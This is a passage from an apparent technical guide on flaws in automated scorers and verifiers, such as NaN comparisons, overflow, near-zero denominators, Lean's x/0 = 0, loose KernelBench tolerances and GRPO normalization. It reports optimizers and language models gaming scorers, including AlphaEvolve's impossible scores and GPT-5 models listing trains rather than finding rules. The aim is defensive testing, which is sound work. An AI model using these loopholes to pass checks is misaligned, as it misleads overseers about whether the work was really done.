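An average also has a denominator, the number of results, which a contestant can shrink by withholding some of them. In *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization*, Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues tested the effect of this in 50 segmentation tasks from 2015. For one algorithm at a time, they removed every result with a Dice score below 0.5 and recomputed the ranking. Of the 396 algorithms that had not won, 25 percent would have come first. In 8 percent of the tasks, any participant could have won this way. Withholding only the worst 5 percent of results would have put 11 percent of the non-winners first.

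This was a simulation, and it used the true scores to pick which results to withhold. Contestants would have to judge by eye, which Reinke and colleagues consider feasible for results that poor. Of the 445 algorithms, 17 percent had in fact submitted incomplete results, though there is no evidence that anyone did so to gain rank. In *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) reviewed 549 tasks from 150 contests and found that 82 percent gave no information on how they handled missing results. Reinke and colleagues recommend giving a missing case the worst possible score, which is 0 for Dice, so the average always covers the same number of cases.

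### When the reference sets the denominator

An optimizer cannot shrink a denominator that comes from the reference answer, but it can learn which outputs score better because of it. Percentage error, for example, divides the size of a forecasting error by the true value. If the true value is 0.001, a forecast of 1 has an error of 99,900 percent, and that one item can outweigh thousands of others.

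The measure also rewards forecasting low. Suppose a shop will sell either 1 item or 100, with equal probability. A forecast of 50 has an expected error of 2,475 percent, because it is off by 4,900 percent if the shop sells only one. A forecast of 1 has an expected error of 49.5 percent, the lowest possible. A model trained on this score learns to forecast 1. Dividing the total error by the total of the true values avoids most of the problem, unless all the true values are close to zero.

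Some versions of percentage error divide by the average of the forecast and the true value. If the true value is 0, forecasts of 0.001 and 1,000 both have an error of 200 percent. The Dice score makes the same kind of jump on an empty scan.

A target of zero would break the toy scorer. If the targets were 0, 20 and 40, the nearly perfect answers 0.001, 20 and 40 would have an infinite error and fail. The answers 0, 500 and −3 would pass, because the correct 0 produces 0/0, which is NaN, and NaN passes the scorer's comparison.

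Log loss is a common score for probability forecasts. If p is the probability given to an event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the loss is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. The loss is infinite when an event given probability 0 happens. When an event given probability 1 happens, the forecast is perfect, but a direct implementation returns NaN because it computes 0 × ln 0, which is zero times minus infinity. Clipping p to between 10⁻¹⁵ and 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ prevents both problems. The clipping limit also sets the maximum loss for a confident wrong forecast, which is about 34.5 for 10⁻¹⁵ and 16.1 for 10⁻⁷.

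Log loss can also reveal the test set's answers to anyone who sees the score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes how Whitehill exploited this in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cancer screening, where Kaggle told contestants their log loss on the test set. Suppose someone submits probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 for two yes-or-no questions. The total loss is 0.12 if both answers are yes, 2.31 if only the second is, 4.71 if only the first is, and 6.91 if neither is, so the score reveals both answers. By working through the test set in small batches, Whitehill reached a log loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth of 848.

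### Dividing by the spread of a group

A training method can still divide by nearly zero when the scorer is well-behaved. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method from the first section, computes advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ.

Suppose seven responses earn 0.500 and one earns 0.501. The mean is 0.500125 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.00033, so the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of 0.000875/0.00033, or about 2.65. It would get the same advantage if it succeeded with a reward of 1 and the other seven failed with 0, because dividing by σ removes the scale of the rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher.

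GRPO code often adds a small constant ε to σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, before dividing by it. If seven responses earn 0.5 and an eighth earns 0.501, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 with ε = 10⁻⁸ but only 0.08 with ε = 0.01. With the larger ε, a response that earns 1 when the other seven earn 0 still gets 2.57. If all eight rewards are equal, any positive ε gives each response an advantage of 0 instead of NaN.

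Tiny differences between rewards matter most when they are noise, as they often are with learned scorers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples the bound.

Small bonuses can cause the same problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earn a small extra reward at each step for predictions. When every attempt in a group fails, the main reward is the same for all of them, so the bonus can supply most of the variation. Making the bonus smaller does not help then, because the group's standard deviation, σ, shrinks with it. The training code pooled up to 200 steps into one group, which allowed advantages of 5 to 9, far larger than a group of four whole attempts could produce.

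The most direct fix is to stop dividing by σ. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and variety of responses when a learned scorer gave noisy, closely spaced rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained with standard GRPO to predict the probabilities of uncertain outcomes became overconfident, while those trained without the division gave well-calibrated probabilities.

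Another option is to drop questions whose responses all score about the same. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests this for image generators, along with using better reward models and adjusting or removing σ. It also warns that inflated advantages encourage reward hacking. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how the three methods treat σ. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards groups where all responses pass or all fail. For pass-or-fail rewards, DAPO's filter removes every group with σ = 0. A filter that only checks for σ = 0 would keep the group with seven rewards of 0.500 and one of 0.501.

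Dividing by σ does limit the advantage that a single extreme score can produce. In a group of K responses, no advantage can exceed √(K − 1), or (K − 1)/√K if the code uses the sample standard deviation. For eight responses, these limits are 2.65 and 2.47. If seven strategies score 2 under the gain/risk formula and one exploits it to score 10,000, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of 2.65, compared with 8,748 without the division. Anyone who removes σ should therefore first make sure that the scorer's own ratios are bounded.

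The same limit weakens punishments. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers trainers who can check only a random sample of responses with a more reliable verifier. A standard statistical remedy is to enlarge each correction to make up for the unchecked responses. But in a group of eight, no penalty can push a caught cheat's advantage below −2.47, and the other seven responses, including cheats that escaped, each get about +0.35. In a worked example with four cheats and four honest failures, the expected push towards cheating was −0.468 when the trainers checked everything and +0.468 when they checked nothing. With the enlarged penalties it was +0.016, so training still slightly favoured cheating. The paper proposes checking whole groups, computing the advantages, and only then scaling up the change.

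### Division by zero in formal proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, so AI developers use it as a scorer. In Lean, x/0 = 0 for every x. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) calls such results "junk values". Other junk values include 0 for an infinite integral and 0 for a derivative that doesn't exist.

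The convention does not make mathematics inconsistent, because the rules that would otherwise cause contradictions have conditions. For example, Lean's theorem that n/n = 1 requires n to be nonzero. One alternative, used in earlier versions of Lean, is to require a proof with every division that the denominator is nonzero, but this made expressions awkward to rewrite. Another is to add an "undefined" truth value. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) argues against this, partly because mathematicians would have to give up classical logic.

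Wayne points out in a blog post on dividing by zero that what is good for a theorem prover may not be good for a programming language. Lean's rule that x/0 = 0 would be a bad choice for an error measure. If the toy scorer used it, any answer to an item with a target of zero would have an error of zero.

For a proof checker, the danger lies in the statement being proved. On paper, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In Lean, one line proves that such a number exists:

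```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The proof uses x = 0, the only value that works. This example is artificial, but a badly translated problem could contain the same loophole, and a model trained to find accepted proofs would earn full reward for using it. The convention can also make a true theorem unprovable. For example, "x/x = 1" is true wherever the left side is defined in ordinary mathematics, but as a Lean statement about all real numbers it fails at x = 0.

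Several teams now look for such statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of Lean benchmarks, uses a program to flag every division without an explicit condition that the denominator is nonzero. A language model then judges whether the theorem's other assumptions rule out zero, as they do for x² + c when c is positive. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a paper on an AI theorem prover, instructs a statement checker to mark a statement as unprovable if it fails because of a junk value, and to name the case. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives a test that can also be done by hand, which is to substitute the degenerate value and check whether the formal statement still matches the original problem. At x = 0, the one-line example states that 1/0 equals 0, which is not part of the original problem.

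## Checking rounding, overflow and comparison tolerances

Most numerical scorers end by comparing an error with a limit. Computers store numbers with limited precision and range, so the measured error is approximate and the limit has to allow for that. Wrong answers can pass because of special values such as NaN, numbers too large or small for their format, approximations inside the calculation, or a limit that is too generous for the task.

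### How NaN passes a comparison

The toy scorer lets NaN through because it rejects an output only if `err > 0.05` is true. A scorer that accepts an output if `err <= 0.05` also gets false, but in that scorer false means rejection. These four ways of writing the rule differ only when the error is NaN:

| Rule | Error 0.03 | Error 0.07 | Error NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if `err > 0.05` | Accept | Reject | Accept |
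| Accept if `not err > 0.05` | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Accept if `err <= 0.05` | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Reject if `not err <= 0.05` | Accept | Reject | Reject |

A rule is safe against NaN if it accepts an output only when a comparison is true. Real scorers sometimes mix safe and unsafe rules, as in the scoring function Georgiev and colleagues published for a puzzle they gave AlphaEvolve, which was to stack blocks so that they extend as far as possible over a table's edge. For a single block, the code rejects a position only if it is too large, so it accepts a block at position NaN and returns a score of NaN. For two or more blocks, the code also rejects the stack unless certain averages lie between two limits, which rules out NaN. Georgiev and colleagues report no exploit of the single-block case.

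A safe comparison does not help if earlier code has removed the NaN. A programmer might write `max(0.0, err)` to rule out negative errors. In Python this returns 0.0 when `err` is NaN, because NaN is not greater than 0.0. Swapping the arguments to `max(err, 0.0)` returns NaN. NumPy's `nanmean` leaves NaNs out of an average, so the answers NaN, 20 and 40 would have an average error of zero in the toy task.

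NaN can also disrupt the ranking of candidates. NumPy's `argmax` returns the position of the highest score, but if any score is NaN, it returns the position of the first NaN. A search program that used `argmax` to choose parents would then select the candidate that made the scorer return NaN.

The simplest defence is to require every number in the output to be finite before computing anything. `np.isfinite(p).all()` does this, but it also returns `True` for an empty output, so the scorer needs to check the output's length too.

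### When extreme values look harmless

Overflow can be harder to spot than NaN because the result may be an ordinary number. Floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, but fixed-size integers usually wrap around. For example, a signed 32-bit integer holds values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to the largest value usually gives the smallest.

| Calculation | True value | Computed value |
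|---|---|---|
| 65,536 squared, as a 32-bit integer | 4,294,967,296 | 0 |
| Absolute value of −2,147,483,648, as a 32-bit integer | 2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 |
| 10³⁰⁸/(10³⁰⁸ + 10³⁰⁸), in 64-bit floating point | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product of 400 probabilities of 0.1, in 64-bit floating point | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0 |

If a scorer squares errors as 32-bit integers, an answer too high by exactly 65,536 has an error of zero. The absolute value in the second row is negative, so it is below any positive limit. In the third row, the total overflows to infinity, and dividing by infinity gives zero. In the last row, a number too close to zero for its format underflows to zero. A scorer that multiplied the probabilities of 400 words would therefore rate a plausible text the same as an impossible one. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead avoids this.

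An early case of overflow dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software for stopping planes on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. According to Lehman and colleagues, near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt grew suspicious because the task should have been hard. The solutions created a force so large that its value rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the plane or pilot and gave a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues call this floating-point overflow, but rolling over is integer behavior. A standard floating-point number would have become infinite, which a limit on force would have caught.

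Optimizers can exploit underflow too. A neural network is linear if each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. Stacking linear layers should add no power, because together they are equivalent to a single layer. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that this equivalence fails for 32-bit floating-point numbers very close to zero. The software replaced most results smaller in magnitude than m = 2⁻¹²⁶ (about 10⁻³⁸) with zero. For example, if a = 2.5m, b = −1.6m and c = m, then (a + b) + c comes out as m and a + (b + c) as 2.5m, while the true sum is 1.9m.

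Ordinary training cannot use this rounding effect, because it calculates gradients as if the arithmetic were exact. An evolutionary method, which needs only the network's results, raised accuracy on unseen handwritten digits from 92 to 96.7 percent. This shows that an optimizer can exploit rounding that does not appear in the formulas. It was not cheating in this case, because the researchers had deliberately scaled the network's values into this range and the gain in accuracy was real.

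### Free energy in simulators

A simulator computes motion in small time steps. The simplest approach, Euler's method, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring has constant energy, but Euler's method multiplies that energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωh is 0.01, the simulated energy grows by 1 percent over 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, it grows by 170 percent over the same number of steps.

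This helps explain the behaviour of swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a simulator in the early 1990s. Lehman and colleagues write that the simulator first used Euler's method, and some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Sims's published simulator uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

In a later experiment by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the candidates could influence the simulator's precision. The team evolved soft robots made of cells, and the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that pushed the cells back out also drove the robots forward. The team set a minimum body size, changed how the simulator chose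 its time step, and increased damping on contact with the ground. Testers should look for any setting that affects a scorer's accuracy, such as a time step or number of samples, and check whether a submission can change it.

### Conditions checked only at sample points

Georgiev and colleagues blame part of AlphaEvolve's "cheating phenomenon" on evaluators that checked conditions such as positivity only at discrete points. They don't say which problem this happened in, but the failure is easy to reproduce. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks only x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes even though it is negative on half the interval. If the scorer also estimates the function's integral by averaging the same samples, it gets 1 instead of 0.

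Georgiev and colleagues describe two similar exploits in detail. The first occurred in the project's first problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score is the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and it always eventually found a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration to get an impossibly high score. The researchers say that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, which worked well on related problems. The integral of such a function is a finite sum, so the calculation cannot miss anything between sample points.

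The other exploit involved graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The problem is to find the smallest share of triangles for each possible share of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The scorer plotted each as a point on a chart, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under the lines. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points can pass below it, through combinations that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, and its score was better than the true optimum.

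The repair relied on the fact that, as the share of edges rises, the smallest possible share of triangles never falls and rises at most three times as fast. The new scorer therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. These lines never go below the true curve, so no choice of points can beat the optimum. AlphaEvolve then converged on the right answer.

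Both exploits were detectable because mathematicians already knew a limit on the score. An open problem may have no known limit, so it matters whether the scorer's errors raise or lower the score. Sampling often favours the submission. For example, the lowest of a set of samples is never below the true minimum, so if a scorer rewards a high minimum, any sampling error can only raise the score. Georgiev and colleagues sampled this way for a problem about polynomials, then rechecked the results with more points.

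For a problem about moving a sofa-like shape through a corridor with two turns, the scoring code was designed so that errors could slightly lower a shape's score but never raise it. The code counted only the small cells of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor. This proved that the best shape has a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimated actual volume of 1.84.

### How a mixed tolerance works

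Many scorers compare a submitted number a with a reference b using the rule

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every value, while rtol, the relative tolerance, allows a fixed fraction of b. A relative tolerance alone would allow no error at all when b is zero. NumPy and PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, both provide this test as a function called `allclose`, which requires every element of an output to pass. With both tolerances set to 0.01, the allowed errors are:

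| Reference b | Allowed error | As a percentage of b |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 101% |
| 0.0000025 | 0.010000025 | about 400,000% |

An answer of zero passes whenever the allowed error is at least as large as the absolute value of the reference b. With these settings, zero passes for any reference with an absolute value up to about 0.0101.

Code that implements the rule by hand can mishandle infinity. When the reference b is infinite, the allowed error is also infinite, so every finite answer passes, but the correct answer fails because infinity minus infinity is NaN. If the code swaps a and b, an infinite answer passes against every finite reference. The library versions handle infinities separately, and by default they treat NaN as unequal to everything, including another NaN.

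### A table of zeros that passes as a softmax

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-processor programs (kernels), includes a task that applies softmax to 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each, so the average correct output is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. For bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three decimal digits of precision, KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.01. That is about 4,000 times the average correct output, so a table of zeros passes. A row that should add up to 1 could add up to anything between about −3,900 and 3,900 and still pass.

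Agarwal, Garg and Singhal reported this flaw in September 2026 in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* They examined 60 of KernelBench's simplest tasks and found that zeros pass on four in bf16. Zeros also pass on two of those four in fp32, a 32-bit format for which the tolerances are 0.0001.

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in bf16 | Zeros pass in fp32 |
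|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.00000402 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.0000398 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

The count covers only tasks where every output can be zero. On other tasks, a kernel could still skip outputs smaller than the tolerance. Planting faults, which a later section covers, gives a better idea of how many errors the tolerance hides.

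Two softmax kernels in the study's results had passed this check. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Each row has 384 blocks, so its outputs added up to 384 instead of 1. The average output was only about 0.001, so the average error was well within the tolerance. KernelBench scored the kernel at 1.741 times the baseline speed, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result.

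The other kernel scored 283× but wrote only 0.3 percent of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because that speed is physically impossible. In bf16 the task has to read about 3.2 gigabytes and write the same amount, so memory bandwidth limits how fast any kernel can run.

Neither kernel set off KernelBench's check for cheating, which looks for calls to ready-made library functions. The study only sampled answers from existing models and didn't train any against the score. The wrong block size looks like an ordinary programming mistake. But developers do train models on such tasks, as with Kevin, described earlier, and training would reinforce a kernel that scored 283×.

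### Checks that do not depend on scale

Agarwal and colleagues propose three replacement checks. The first measures error relative to the whole output. The L2 norm of the error must be less than 2 percent of the L2 norm of the correct output, and the largest error must be less than 5 percent of the largest correct value. The second compares the fraction of the output that the kernel wrote with the fraction of the correct output that is nonzero. The third tests known properties of the operation, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

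Any one of these checks catches both kernels, but an optimizer could pass two of them by filling the table with 1/393,216, because that writes the whole output and makes each row add up to 1. This kernel would fail only the relative-error check. Its error would be about 28 percent if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, as the largest output suggests.

The relative-error check can miss errors in small values because the largest values dominate it. Suppose the correct output is a single 1,000 and a hundred 1s. A kernel that returns 1,000 and a hundred zeros passes, because its overall error is 1 percent and its largest single error is 0.1 percent of the largest value. The check on how much the kernel wrote would catch the zeros, but not if the kernel wrote 0.5 in their place. A scorer therefore needs all three checks, and should apply the relative-error check separately to parts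 of the output that differ greatly in size.

Testers can also check for the original flaw directly by dividing each task's largest correct output by the absolute tolerance. If the result is 1 or less, an output of all zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues nearly repeated the flaw in their own benchmark of 12 tasks based on recommendation systems. In the first draft, one task's largest output was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the tolerance. After they changed the starting values, the smallest ratio across the tasks was 38.9.

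### Whether tighter tolerances solve the problem

A tighter tolerance would have caught some of these errors. At 0.0001, the kernel with the wrong block size fails, but zeros still pass. Rejecting zeros on the softmax task requires an absolute tolerance below about 0.000004.

That would be far too strict for other tasks, because correct programs also differ by rounding. In bf16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Two correct kernels can easily round to neighbouring values, and one would fail if both tolerances were 0.0001. No single absolute tolerance suits both outputs near 1 and outputs near 0.000004.

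The order of operations also affects rounding. In bf16, 256 + 1 is 256, because the next number bf16 can represent is 258 and the tie rounds down. Adding 393,216 ones in bf16 one at a time therefore gets stuck at 256, while adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 393,216. Kernels usually avoid the largest errors by adding in higher precision, but they still add in different orders and get slightly different results.

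Using only a relative tolerance fails for a different reason. When large positive and negative terms cancel, the correct output can be close to zero, and even a tiny rounding error is huge relative to it. Agarwal and colleagues ran into this when they divided errors by the correct value, with a minimum denominator of 10⁻¹². Three correct convolution kernels appeared to have relative errors of 10¹¹. An error of 0.1 produces that figure when the correct value is zero.

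The same three kernels also appeared to have errors of 140 percent, because the code had given them different random weights from the reference. The size of the error suggested that the outputs were unrelated, since two unrelated random outputs of equal magnitude typically differ by √2, or 141 percent. Fixing these mistakes revealed three real speedups. Agarwal and colleagues made ten measurement errors and found four of them by running a known-correct, hand-written kernel through the whole pipeline. Testers therefore need correct submissions as well as worthless ones, ideally with several correct ones that do the arithmetic in different ways.

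*VeriGeo* (2026) presents a system that generates and checks geometry questions and tries to reduce false negatives in two ways. The system scales its tolerance to the quantities it compares, so two vectors of length 1,000 may differ by 0.001 and still count as equal. But the tolerance never falls below 10⁻⁶, so any two vectors shorter than half that also count as equal. When certain checks fail, the system rounds the coordinates to fractions with denominators of at most 1,024 and repeats the check with exact arithmetic. The paper reports that this materially reduces false negatives.

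The rounding can also create false positives, because it can move a coordinate by nearly 0.0005. For example, the point (0.5, 0.0004) is not on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 0), but rounding moves it onto the line, and the exact check accepts it. This may do little harm when the system is checking its own questions, but if the check were used as a reward, it would accept errors hundreds of times larger than the original tolerance.

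A small tolerance is sometimes harmless, as in a popular test for AI search programs that involves packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that projects check this task with different tolerances, and that AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276. A rival system, ShinkaEvolve, later reached 2.635983283 with a checker that allowed errors of up to 10⁻⁶, according to *ShinkaEvolve* (2025).

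Shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁶ makes any packing that passes the tolerant check exactly valid, and it lowers the sum of the 26 radii by 0.000026. ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve was 0.00012, so the tolerance cannot explain it. Shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁸ was enough to make ShinkaEvolve's packing exactly valid, and lowered the sum by only 0.00000026. A separate run with the exact checker reached 2.635977709, which also beats AlphaEvolve.

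A strict tolerance seems to reject little good work on circle-packing tasks. *SpecEvo* (2026) examined failed attempts to pack 21 circles into a rectangle. Overlapping circles were by far the most common fault, but the overlaps were so large that a looser tolerance would have accepted almost none of these attempts. Programs can also save their answers for a stricter check later. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reread its saved packings as exact decimal numbers and tested them with zero tolerance. It could not test a competing system, OpenEvolve, this way because that system's final coordinates were no longer available.

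Before choosing a tolerance, testers should find out how far apart the scores of right and wrong answers are. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to arrange cylinders of equal radius so that each touches all the others. The score was the sum of squared errors in the distances between cylinders, so a perfect arrangement would score zero. The code also required the cylinders to touch inside a cube with sides of length 100, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit numerical inaccuracies. Mathematicians had already shown that seven cylinders can be arranged this way, and for seven the error fell to about 10⁻²³. Whether eight can is an open question, and for eight the error never fell below 0.003. Almost any tolerance between those two numbers would separate the cases, but a tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted a false solution for eight cylinders.

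## Stating the properties a correct score must have

In the checks described so far, a tester picks an answer by hand and knows what it should score. A program can generate thousands of strange answers a second, but nobody knows in advance what each one should score. If a random list of numbers scores 0.62, the tester needs some way to tell whether 0.62 is right.

Software testers call this the oracle problem. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as a situation in which verifying a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. A second program written to compute the right score is another scorer, which also has to be checked. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020), a tutorial on property-based testing, advises against writing one because it can take as much work as the original, and a programmer who misunderstood the task the first time may well repeat the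 mistake.

Hughes's first example is a function that reverses a list. A test can reverse a random list twice and check that the original comes back, without having to predict the reversed list. This works for any list, but the test is weak because a function that returns every list unchanged also passes.

### Seven properties to start with

The table applies seven properties to the toy scorer `reward(p, t)`, where `p` holds the answers and `t` holds the targets for the same items. `null` is an empty array, `perm` is a random order, `k` is a positive number, and `wrong` is an answer that should fail.

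| Property | Test | Flaws it exposes | Toy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is finite and in range | `0 <= reward(p, t) <= 1` | Near-zero denominators, NaN scores | Satisfies it |
| A null answer scores no more than a stated floor (here 0) | `reward(null, null) <= 0` | Checks that pass when there is nothing to check | Violates it |
| Removing a correct part `i` never raises the score | `reward(np.delete(p, i), np.delete(t, i)) <= reward(p, t)` | Averages that penalize correct items | Satisfies it |
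| Reordering the items leaves the score unchanged | `reward(p[perm], t[perm]) == reward(p, t)` | Mismatched pairs, special treatment of the first item | Satisfies it |
| Rescaling the units leaves the score unchanged | `reward(k*p, k*t) == reward(p, t)` | Absolute tolerances | Satisfies it |
| The reference solution gets full marks | `reward(t, t) == 1` | Parsing errors, undefined values such as 0/0 | Satisfies it |
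| A known-wrong answer fails | `reward(wrong, t) == 0` | Loose tolerances, NaN answers | Violates it |

The range test also rejects a NaN score. A score with no upper limit needs a separate check that it is finite. Reordering can change the last digits of a sum, so the reordering test needs a small tolerance for graded scores. A power of two is a good choice of `k` for rescaling because multiplying by it normally causes no rounding.

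Several flaws from earlier sections violate these properties. If the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01, an answer of 0 passes against a reference of 0.0000025 but fails when both numbers are multiplied by a million. If a scorer gives 0 to a scan that was correctly left blank, a team can raise its average by not submitting those scans. Individual tasks also have their own properties, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

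The toy scorer satisfies five of the seven properties despite its three flaws. It passes the range test because it turns a NaN error into a score of 1, which is within range. Applying a range test to `err` as well would catch the NaN.

The removal test misses the toy scorer's reward for skipping items. When an output fails, its average error is above 5 percent, and removing a correct answer raises that average further. An optimizer can raise the score by removing a wrong answer, such as the 12 in 12, 20, 40. Since the task asks for all three numbers, the tester can require that removing any part, right or wrong, never raises the score. That rule would be wrong for an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers, because a blank should score higher than a wrong answer there.

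### Comparing scores on related inputs

The removal, reordering and rescaling tests compare two scores without requiring the correct value of either, an approach called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of a 1998 report, proposed it as a way to build new tests from ones a program has already passed, without assuming an oracle. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) lists it as one of the two most influential partial oracles, along with comparing two programs that should agree.

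Researchers usually use the method to test models, by changing a model's input and checking how its output changes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) uses it to test graders. Xin took 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems, rewrote each in up to 43 ways and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. No human has to judge the answers, because the type of rewrite determines the correct verdict. Rejecting a rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as one that adds a full stop, is a false negative, and accepting one that changes the meaning, such as one that adds 1, is a false positive.

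This audit produced the acceptance rates of 53.8 to 95.2 percent mentioned in the first section. For the default settings of math-verify, a widely used library, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0 percent of the failures, although an earlier report had blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. Two configurations of the library gave different results on 49.9 percent of the meaning-preserving rewrites.

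Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have no false positives. Ray found a similar case when testing a validator for tool calls, the structured commands a model sends to other software. The validator accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not parse any of them.

### Renaming the objects in a task

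*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a metamorphic test to check whether language models were exploiting a scorer. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the scorer runs the model's rule and checks that every train gets the right label, rather than comparing the rule with a reference. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name (train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound, and so on) without finding a rule.

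Isomorphic perturbation testing gives every train and car a new name, keeps attributes such as colour the same, and scores the model's original output on the renamed task. If h is the output, T the task and φ(T) the renamed task, a correct score must satisfy score(h, T) = score(h, φ(T)). The red-car rule passes both times, but a list that mentions train0 fails the second time because no train has that name any more. Helff and colleagues count an output as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one.

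Renaming also exposes rules that a ban on lists would have missed. In one case, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but the rule was that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, with 250 at each of four difficulty levels. These are some of the results:

| Model | Shortcuts, all tasks | Genuine rules, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 |
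|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% | 0 |

On the hardest tasks, a scorer that checked only the labels would have given GPT-5 Nano about 77 percent and GPT-5 about 50 percent, ranking the weaker model well above the stronger one. Across all the models, 459 of the 500 shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks, and GPT-5 Mini took more shortcuts when it had more computing time to reason.

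Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning against automatic verifiers. The eight models they classed as trained without it took no shortcuts. But neither did two OLMo-3 models that had such training, and the training method for OpenAI's models is an assumption. The project's results page, *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, lists more exceptions, including Gemini 3 Flash (preview), which took no shortcuts and found genuine rules for 80.8 percent of the tasks, nearly as many as GPT-5. The training seems to make the shortcut possible but not inevitable. Longer training may increase the risk, since OLMo-3.1 had longer reinforcement learning than OLMo-3 and took 13 shortcuts.

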